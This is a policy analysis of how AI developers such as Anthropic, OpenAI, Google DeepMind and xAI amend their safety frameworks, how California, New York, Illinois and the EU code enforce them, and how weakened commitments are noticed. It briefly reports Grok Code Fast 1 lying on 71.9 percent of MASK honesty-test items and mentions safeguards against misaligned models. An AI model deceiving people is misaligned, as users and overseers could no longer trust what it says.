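Anthropic could fix the mismatch with a sentence saying whether meeting the threshold through expected progress makes any existing model highly capable. A more thorough fix would give outside review its own, lower threshold, since a review is far less burdensome than a delay and is useful earlier. Anthropic has left room for this in every version since 3.0, where it wrote that it "may be sensible to add earlier" thresholds with less demanding requirements. By version 3.4, it had rewritten the existing threshold twice but had not added an earlier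 one.

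## Which version binds a company, and who can enforce it

When a clause in a safety framework is unclear, the company that wrote it usually decides what it means. But since January 2026, California has been able to seek fines from large AI developers that break their own frameworks, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws cover the document that a company publishes to comply with them, which may not be its best-known one. All three states require companies to publish and justify material changes to that document, but none forbids weakening it. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to forbidding that.

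A company's board and staff, the reviewers it hires, regulators and courts can all do something when the company breaks a commitment, but much less when it amends one.

### Staff, directors and hired reviewers

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the RSP can report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work under that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation, and to update the Board quarterly on all such reports. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the Board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public.

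This procedure doesn't help an employee who objects to an amendment, because a company that follows the amended policy isn't breaking it. The employee can criticise the change in public but has no vote on it. The Board could even approve an amendment that permits what someone has just reported as a breach.

Hired reviewers have no formal say over amendments. The yearly procedural reviewer could find that a Risk Report came out late, but not that its conclusions were wrong. The outside reviewers of Risk Reports judge those conclusions. After an amendment, the procedural reviewer has to use the new text as the standard.

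### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the company's internal use of its models.

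The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the term, so companies have to decide which amendments count as material.

A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A researcher who finds a clear breach can publish the evidence or send it to the Attorney General, but can't sue the company under this law.

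SB 53 limits what a company can delete from its framework more than what it can weaken. A company couldn't stop addressing thresholds, because the law requires its framework to cover them. But it could raise every threshold, or replace a promise to halt development with a promise to consider halting, as long as it published the change and gave a reason, even a poor one.

The 30-day period also leaves some doubt about which version applies. Suppose a company removes a testing requirement on 1 March, releases an untested model on 10 March, and publishes the amendment on 31 March. It met the deadline, but when it released the model, the public could see only the old requirement. The Attorney General could argue that the company had to follow its published framework, since the law requires it to publish the same framework it complies with. The company could reply that the law expressly allows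 it to publish a change after making it. Anthropic avoids this problem with its own rule that it must publish a new RSP by the day the RSP takes effect.

The law also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious AI incidents when they tell the Attorney General about a violation of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Someone who knows only that a company broke a voluntary policy may have little to report, because that doesn't necessarily violate SB 53.

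### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily negotiated amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on frameworks follow California's almost word for word, including the 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying a material modification (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). But New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. That could make it harder for a company to satisfy New York's law with a vague document.

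The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General can sue, but the law gives private citizens no right to do so.

An earlier text of the RAISE Act, available from Counsel Stack, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company couldn't have made such a release legal by weakening its framework first. The amended law relies on the company's own commitments instead. California's legislators also dropped a requirement from SB 53 for independent audits starting in 2030. The California State Assembly's analysis lists the removal among the changes made to address opposition.

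New York is still building the capacity to enforce its law. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois has the same 30-day rule on amendments and is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditors will see unredacted documents and must report any material deviations from the law's requirements. But the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, and the auditor will compare the company's conduct with whatever framework it has by then.

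### The European code

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has stricter rules on recording changes. Every update to a framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the company changed the text. The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the update.

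A company that signs the code must also assess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that it isn't following the framework. The assessment must list every time the company didn't follow the framework and give the reasons. None of the three state laws appears to require such a list from the company itself.

The code also requires a framework to remain "at least state-of-the-art" after an update, and a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. These rules could stop a company from weakening its framework, but only in some cases. "State-of-the-art" is judged against the best methods available, so a company whose old commitments went beyond them could drop the extra ones. Each company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them to the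 AI Office.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company can comply with the AI Act in other ways. Following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), starting on 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, get access to models or order recalls. For models already on the market when the rules began in 2025, enforcement starts in 2027.

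Outsiders see less of this process than the AI Office does. The code requires companies to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as that summary in Europe, and as the full legal framework in California. The text that OpenAI must follow under the European code may therefore contain commitments that the public can't read.

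| Law or code | Rule on changes | Does it forbid weakening? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | No | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | No | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (framework duties from January 2028) | The same | No | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
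| EU code of practice | Changelog for every update; unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days | Only below the state of the art or an acceptable level of risk | European Commission, through the AI Act |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's case.

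Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to have protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. In the introduction to its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models also capable of long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the text was not ambiguous. The Attorney General doesn't appear to have announced any finding or lawsuit over the matter.

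To win a case under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework at the time. It probably was, since OpenAI didn't publish the Frontier Governance Framework until May. The Attorney General would also have to show that the safeguards fell short, and OpenAI's own report provides some evidence that they did. The hardest part would be showing that the clause applied.

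The Midas Project took a High rating in cybersecurity to be enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI read the condition as also requiring autonomy, which it couldn't reliably test for, so it might never have to conclude that the condition was met. Six months later, with Astra, OpenAI paused work because it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. If it had treated uncertainty about autonomy the same way in February, the safeguards would have applied under either reading.

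The ambiguity might not protect OpenAI in court. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a judge would have to choose between the two readings. Ambiguous wording makes a breach harder to prove, but the larger obstacle is that only one official can take the question to a judge, and OpenAI's interpretation stands if that official does nothing.

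### When critics and companies disagree about scope

Clearer wording has limited effect, because a company can still dispute which models a precise threshold covers. Gallagher reports that in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It had also said only that it "may utilize" its thresholds.

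Google had a dispute of this kind in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. At the time, the Frontier Safety Framework required a new risk assessment after a "material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing assessment still applied, and that additional safety tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

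In April, Google DeepMind amended the disputed clause so that it depends partly on the company's own view of its earlier reasoning. A critic making the same complaint today would have to show what Google DeepMind believed, which is much harder than comparing two benchmark scores. A similar release is therefore less likely to count as a breach in future, though the amendment doesn't change what the old text required in February. The timing doesn't prove that the complaint caused the amendment.

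### Why a legal framework may be thinner

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but didn't use the RSP to comply with the law. Instead, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher calls this document significantly thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The RSP, which Anthropic describes as its "voluntary framework", contains the more detailed promises.

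SB 53 encourages this division because it penalises a company for breaking its promises but doesn't require those promises to be strict. Suppose a company has a 3 percent chance each year of accidentally breaking any one checkable promise, and that these chances are independent. With 40 promises in its legal framework, it has a 70 percent chance of breaking at least one in a year (1 − 0.97⁴⁰). With eight, the chance is 22 percent. Anthropic had such an accident under its first RSP, when it finished one round of tests three days late. If its legal framework now included a similar deadline, missing it could be a violation, though the size of the penalty would depend on the severity.

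The fine itself is too small to explain much. According to Gallagher, Anthropic was earning at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, or $1 million in less than half an hour. A company probably worries more about the publicity from a lawsuit, the internal documents it might have to hand over, and an official ruling that it broke its safety promises.

Anthropic has legitimate reasons for keeping the documents separate. The legal document has a wider scope because SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while the RSP concerns much larger catastrophes. Combining them could make the RSP longer and less focused. But the difference in scope doesn't explain why the legal document lacks firm safeguards. Anthropic could have copied its strongest promises into that document and added the law's definitions.

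The separation also affects which amendments the law covers. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 by changing the RSP. If the Frontier Compliance Framework is Anthropic's only legal framework, SB 53 didn't require the company to justify or publish that change. Anthropic did both under its own rules.

The Attorney General could challenge this arrangement. SB 53 defines a framework as a company's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the RSP seems to fit that description whatever Anthropic calls it. OpenAI has written that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, which would support a similar argument against OpenAI. A company could reply that the law requires it to publish one framework and lets it choose which. No court appears to have decided this.

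### What legal force has improved

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the state laws. It argues that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and is the right way to start regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, a company that quietly weakens its legal framework now takes a new risk, because it must publish the change and give a reason that critics can examine, and its employees can tell the Attorney General if it does neither.

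Some evidence suggests that the law has improved how companies record changes. OpenAI promises a changelog only for the framework it wrote for regulators, and Google DeepMind published its first changelog of substantive changes nine months after the EU published a code that requires one. The timing is consistent with the code having prompted Google DeepMind's changelog, but there may have been another reason.

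There is less evidence that legal force has kept the commitments themselves strong. Google DeepMind weakened its rule on reassessing upgraded models in the same update. Disclosure makes a silent change riskier, but a company willing to defend a weaker rule in public can still adopt it.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's lack of prescribed standards a strength because policymakers can't define the best methods while the technology is changing so quickly. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't want companies to write the rules for their own audits either. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is so easy to follow that an auditor would probably find the company had followed it.

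Gallagher's alternative is modelled on financial accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards and a government agency oversees the board. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee independent organisations that audit large developers. Licensing would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor. But to stop a company from weakening its framework, the auditors would also need a minimum standard that the company couldn't amend.

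### Public statements and deception law

A voluntary framework can still have some legal force through rules against false statements. SB 53 bars materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they concern the framework the law requires. If Anthropic claimed to have followed its voluntary RSP when it hadn't, California might have a case. But SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would give Anthropic a defence it wouldn't have if it broke the required framework.

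Federal consumer protection law could apply in a similar way. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies for possible violations. The agency is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it can examine whether public safety claims were true without a special AI law or a designated framework. The subpoenas demand evidence, but they don't show that either company misled anyone.

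Deception law applies more easily to a company that breaks a promise than to one that amends it. A company that openly announces a weaker policy isn't misleading people about its current rules. It would be more exposed to a deception claim if it kept promoting a commitment after deciding to abandon it. Anthropic's staff could see discussion of something like version 3 of the RSP more than a year before the Board approved it, but that doesn't show the company had already decided to make the change. A regulator would need internal records to show when the company decided, because the published versions don't include that information.

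## How a weakened commitment is noticed or missed

Laws that require companies to publish changes to their safety frameworks help only if someone finds the changes that matter. This can be hard because a new version may run to dozens of pages, few readers remember the old one, and the quickest guide to the differences is usually a summary by the company that made the changes.

### How a promise can disappear in public

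A dropped commitment is easiest to miss when the whole framework is rewritten. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to keep searching for kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had identified yet. It left this promise out of version 2, which changed so much else that the omission was easy to overlook.

A changed definition is even harder to notice, because the promise that depends on it is worded the same as before. In July 2026, Anthropic raised its threshold for automated research, which changed when its promises to delay apply, but it did not reword the promises themselves.

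A company can also move a promise into a document that doesn't bind it. A reader who searches for the old wording will still find it and may not realise that it is no longer binding. Goals in such a document are easy to change. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, so it replaced the Roadmap goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the ongoing work. This change reflected progress, and Anthropic announced it on its policy page. But Anthropic could have replaced a hard goal with an easy one in the same way, and a redline of the RSP wouldn't have shown the change.

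Small cuts can also go unnoticed in an update that adds a lot. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that a safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary", but it also introduced the critical level for harmful manipulation, which was much bigger news than the change in wording.

### Changelogs and redlines

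Unlike a comparison of two versions, a changelog can give the reason for a change. In its website entry for version 3.4, Anthropic disclosed that it had reduced staff access to unredacted Risk Reports and explained why it had introduced coverage dates.

The entry for version 3.0 is much less useful, although that version changed far more. Anthropic calls it a "comprehensive rewrite", links to a post for the reasoning, and describes two new features, the Roadmaps and the Risk Reports, but doesn't mention any removals. Someone who read only this entry wouldn't learn that Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. The linked post explains that decision, but Anthropic introduced the post as a discussion of "some of the thinking behind the changes" and didn't explain smaller removals, such as that of nuclear and radiological weapons.

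*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes Anthropic's promise in version 2.0 to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". But that version's changelog left out at least five important changes, including the footnote about competitors.

A redline marks the changes between two versions of a policy, so readers can use it to check the developer's summary. For version 3.1, Anthropic's website describes two clarifications that don't significantly change the policy, plus smaller edits "for style and clarity". A redline shows that Anthropic also deleted the word "separate" from the rule on internal reviewers, which a reader comparing two clean copies could easily miss.

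Anthropic mostly provides redlines for its smallest updates. It lists them for version 2.2, which amended a single footnote, and for the small updates since version 3.0, but not for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, in which it loosened or dropped several of its main promises. Omitting one for version 3.0 is excusable, since a redline of a complete rewrite marks almost every line. But version 2.1 changed only a few passages, so a redline would have been short and easy to read.

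The missing redline may have affected how quickly people noticed, but the timing of Claude Opus 4's release probably mattered more. Ryan Greenblatt criticised the insider footnote nine days after version 2.2 took effect, while Lovely's article on the broken promise about the next level appeared 52 days after version 2.1. Both wrote just as the release was drawing attention to the policy.

### Automated trackers and human readers

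Software could in principle check every framework daily and report each edit. After OpenAI published a new article, it appeared in the "Keep reading" list on the web page of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. On 21 July 2026 ConductAtlas (2026) mistakenly reported this as an update to the framework, though it fairly rated the change as low in severity and described it as apparently editorial. When the list changed again on 11 August, ConductAtlas wrongly reported that the framework "now leads with this cybersecurity-focused governance piece", although the article was not part of the framework.

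Missed changes are worse than false alarms, which only waste time. The text ConductAtlas compared had only eight sentences, so it must have come from the web page that introduces the framework, not the framework itself. OpenAI could have replaced the full document without changing any of those sentences. A better tracker would also compare the documents, but it would still have missed the monitoring rule that OpenAI announced a week after the second false alarm, because the rule was in a blog post.

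The Midas Project relies on people to read the documents and publishes their findings on a dashboard called Watchtower. Several of the cases Gallagher describes involved no edit. To question the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, someone had to compare two distant passages of OpenAI's safety report with each other and with the Preparedness Framework. The group's complaint about Google's Deep Think update also depended on asking a spokesperson questions. Tracking only the RSP would have missed the separate framework Anthropic wrote for California's law.

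Human readers are selective about what they examine, and those who run watchdog groups usually have views about what the rules should be. Readers can also disagree about what a document says. One reader commenting on Anthropic's announcement of version 2.0 on the forum LessWrong complained that staff would now design and run tests "on the fly". Another replied that the first version hadn't fully specified any tests either, but conceded that they might be misreading one or both versions. A redline would have put the two passages side by side, though the readers might still have disagreed about what the passages meant.

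### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Risk-management researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against a fixed checklist. They first published their results in late 2025 and revised the study in 2026. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework because version 3.0 came out after they had finished their assessment.

The checklist has 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One criterion asks whether the company defines the most risk it is willing to accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths. The researchers scored each framework at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion, and gave "we may" a lower score than "we will". Two of them scored the frameworks first, and two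 others reviewed the scores. They read more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining their scores and suggesting improvements.

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion, which is shown in the last column of the table.

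| Area | Median | Highest score | Ceiling from best existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because they compare AI companies with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Still, a typical company could triple its score by copying promises that other companies have already made, so the lack of a known method can't be the only obstacle. Some of those promises may have been easy to make, because a company whose models are far from dangerous gives up little by making them. Companies outside the five leading developers earned the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

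The ranking also depends on what the researchers chose to measure. They counted only what companies had written in their frameworks, and scored Meta at 21 percent and Google DeepMind at 20 percent. The website AI Lab Watch, which uses broader evidence, gave Google DeepMind the same score but gave Meta 5 percent. The researchers also disclosed that their organisation had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

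### What the researchers found between versions

The first edition of the study noted that OpenAI had dropped its search for unknown risks, but the 2026 edition has a section on changed commitments. Two companies updated their frameworks during the assessment, so the researchers could score the old and new versions on the same criteria. Both new versions scored lower, and the researchers found no clear justification for the changes.

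xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and a fuller version in August. In the draft, it committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but in the later version it wrote only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so, and it dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded those thresholds in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. xAI appears to have removed a limit just after crossing it, though it could argue that it had never fully adopted the draft's limits, since Gallagher describes the draft as consisting largely of placeholders.

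The other was Google DeepMind, whose version 3.0 lost points for five changes. One was the new wording on safety cases. Another replaced a list of evidence for monitoring after release, such as attempted misuse and the results of continued testing, with only the phrase "post-market monitoring". The other three were vaguer capability levels, the new allowance for rivals' weak safeguards, and the removal of the names of the company's internal councils. The researchers' table lists only changes that lowered a score, so it doesn't show whether the update was worse on balance. The same version also extended safety cases to some internal uses of the company's models.

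The researchers cautioned that a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public text, or may have learned that an earlier promise was badly designed. Without a changelog or an explanation, outsiders can't tell these cases from a lowered standard. The researchers pointed to Anthropic's version 3.0 as evidence that companies can be more open, because Anthropic gave extensive public reasons for removing its promise to pause. That is fair, but explaining the main change doesn't replace a complete list of changes.

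The overall score would be a poor way to detect weakened commitments. Google DeepMind lost points on the advisory committee criterion for removing its councils' names. That criterion makes up 16.7 percent of a subsection that counts for 20 percent of governance, which is a quarter of the total. If the company's score on the criterion fell from 50 to 10 percent, its overall score would drop by 40 × 0.167 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.33 percentage points.

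Differences in judgement can easily hide a change that small. Between the two editions of the study, OpenAI's governance score fell from 39 to 35 percent and G42's from 42 to 38 percent. Neither company had updated its framework during the assessment, but the researchers judged the same text differently. A four-point drop in governance lowers the overall score by one point, which is three times the effect of the missing councils. The calculated ceiling also rose from 52 to 54 percent. Someone looking for weakened commitments will therefore find the written explanations for each criterion more useful than the totals.

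This kind of checklist can also miss a changed definition. The researchers assessed whether a company had made a commitment, and acknowledged they couldn't judge whether the underlying process was any good. A company could raise a threshold, describe the new one just as clearly, and keep its full score.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers more than the frameworks, but its reviewers noticed the largest recent weakening and recommended that Anthropic reverse a change made in version 3.0 of the RSP. They also said the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides. They still praised Anthropic's commitments to third-party audits, but such a short summary can't show how rarely the RSP requires an outside review of a Risk Report. To find out whether a particular promise has weakened,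 a reader still has to compare its wording across versions.

### Tracing one rule by hand

Anthropic's rule on how often it tests its models has changed twice. In version 1.0, the company promised to test whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The time limit mattered because better prompting and tools can make a model more capable without another large training run.

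In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of that policy. It had finished a round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without amending the policy, though one reading of the text required an amendment. Finally, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best.

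Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The lack of basic testing techniques seems the most serious, because it can make a model look less capable than it is, but Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much. It responded by tracking such gaps systematically, and it changed the policy to address the other three lapses. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking whether it followed them.

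Anthropic responded to a three-day delay, about 3 percent of the three-month interval, by doubling the interval to six months. Its argument that the extra days had improved the tests would also have justified a four-month interval or a short grace period. Still, outsiders could easily notice the change because both versions had a rule about the same activity with a different number, and Anthropic announced the change and gave its reason.

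The next change is much harder to follow. The table of contents in Anthropic's version 2.0 lists sections on "Capability Assessment" and "Follow-Up Capability Assessment". Version 3.0 has neither heading and adds a section on Risk Reports with a part called "Scope and Timing". Software that compared the two texts would mark the old sections as deleted and the new one as inserted, without showing that the new one had replaced them. Version 3.0 sets no fixed interval for tests, and its "three to six" months applies to publishing reports. A reader who searched only for the number of months might conclude that the testing rule had stayed the same or become stricter.

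| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must do regularly | Test its models | Test its models | Publish a Risk Report |
| Interval | At most three months | At most six months | Three to six months |
| Minimum per year | Four | Two | Two |
| What requires extra work sooner | Fourfold growth in effective compute | Fourfold growth in effective compute | Public release of a significantly more capable model |

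Whether the duty weakened depends on whether the rule was meant to keep the public informed or to catch new dangers early. Version 3 does more to inform the public, because Anthropic has to publish its risk assessment and can hardly write a credible one without recent tests. It does less for early detection, because Anthropic can choose which tests to run and when, and growth in computing power no longer triggers them automatically.

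The coverage date added in version 3.4 can lengthen the public's wait to read about an improvement to a model. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 July that covers events up to 1 June, and on 2 June it gives an existing model much better tools. The next report may not appear until 1 January, seven months after the improvement. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to test the improved model within three months, although it wouldn't have had to publish a full report. Anthropic used the full 30 days allowed between the coverage date and publication the first time it could, publishing its August 2026 report on the 14th with a coverage date of 15 July.

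On balance, the duty to test weakened in both steps, while the duty to publish became stronger in the second. Under the coding scheme, the new reports wouldn't count as a pure addition because they partly replace the rule that Anthropic removed. The practical loss has probably been small so far, since Anthropic releases new models often and tests them each time. The loss would matter more if Anthropic kept improving a model internally for months without releasing it.

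### What a usable change record would contain

A company could do most of this tracing for its readers. For a small update, a redline and a reason for each change would be enough. For a rewrite, the company would also need a table showing where each obligation in the old version went, or that it was dropped. In a table for Anthropic's version 3.0, the entry for the testing interval might have read "Test at least every six months: dropped, and partly replaced by regular Risk Reports."

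When a company changes a definition, the record should list every promise that uses it and give an example of a case that the new definition treats differently. Anthropic gave such an example in version 3.4 but didn't list the promises affected. The record should also cover promises that move to or from other documents, including blog posts, because a redline of a single document can't show where they went or came from.

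The work is modest. The researchers who scored twelve frameworks had to work out what each company meant, and they wrote an average of about 8,000 words per framework. A company already knows what it meant and would have to explain only what changed. The record for version 2.2 of the RSP would have been a single row. Companies that have signed the European code must already explain how and why they changed their frameworks, so their main extra task would be the table of old obligations.

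Listing dropped promises takes work and can expose a company to criticism from journalists, competitors and regulators. Its lawyers may also object to admitting that a rule became weaker when they could call the change a clarification. If honest records attract more criticism than vague ones, companies may also make fewer precise promises. Anthropic took some of this risk in 2024, when it published its own shortfalls next to the rules it was relaxing. A company could still mislabel a change, but any reader could challenge the label if the old and new wording appeared side by side.
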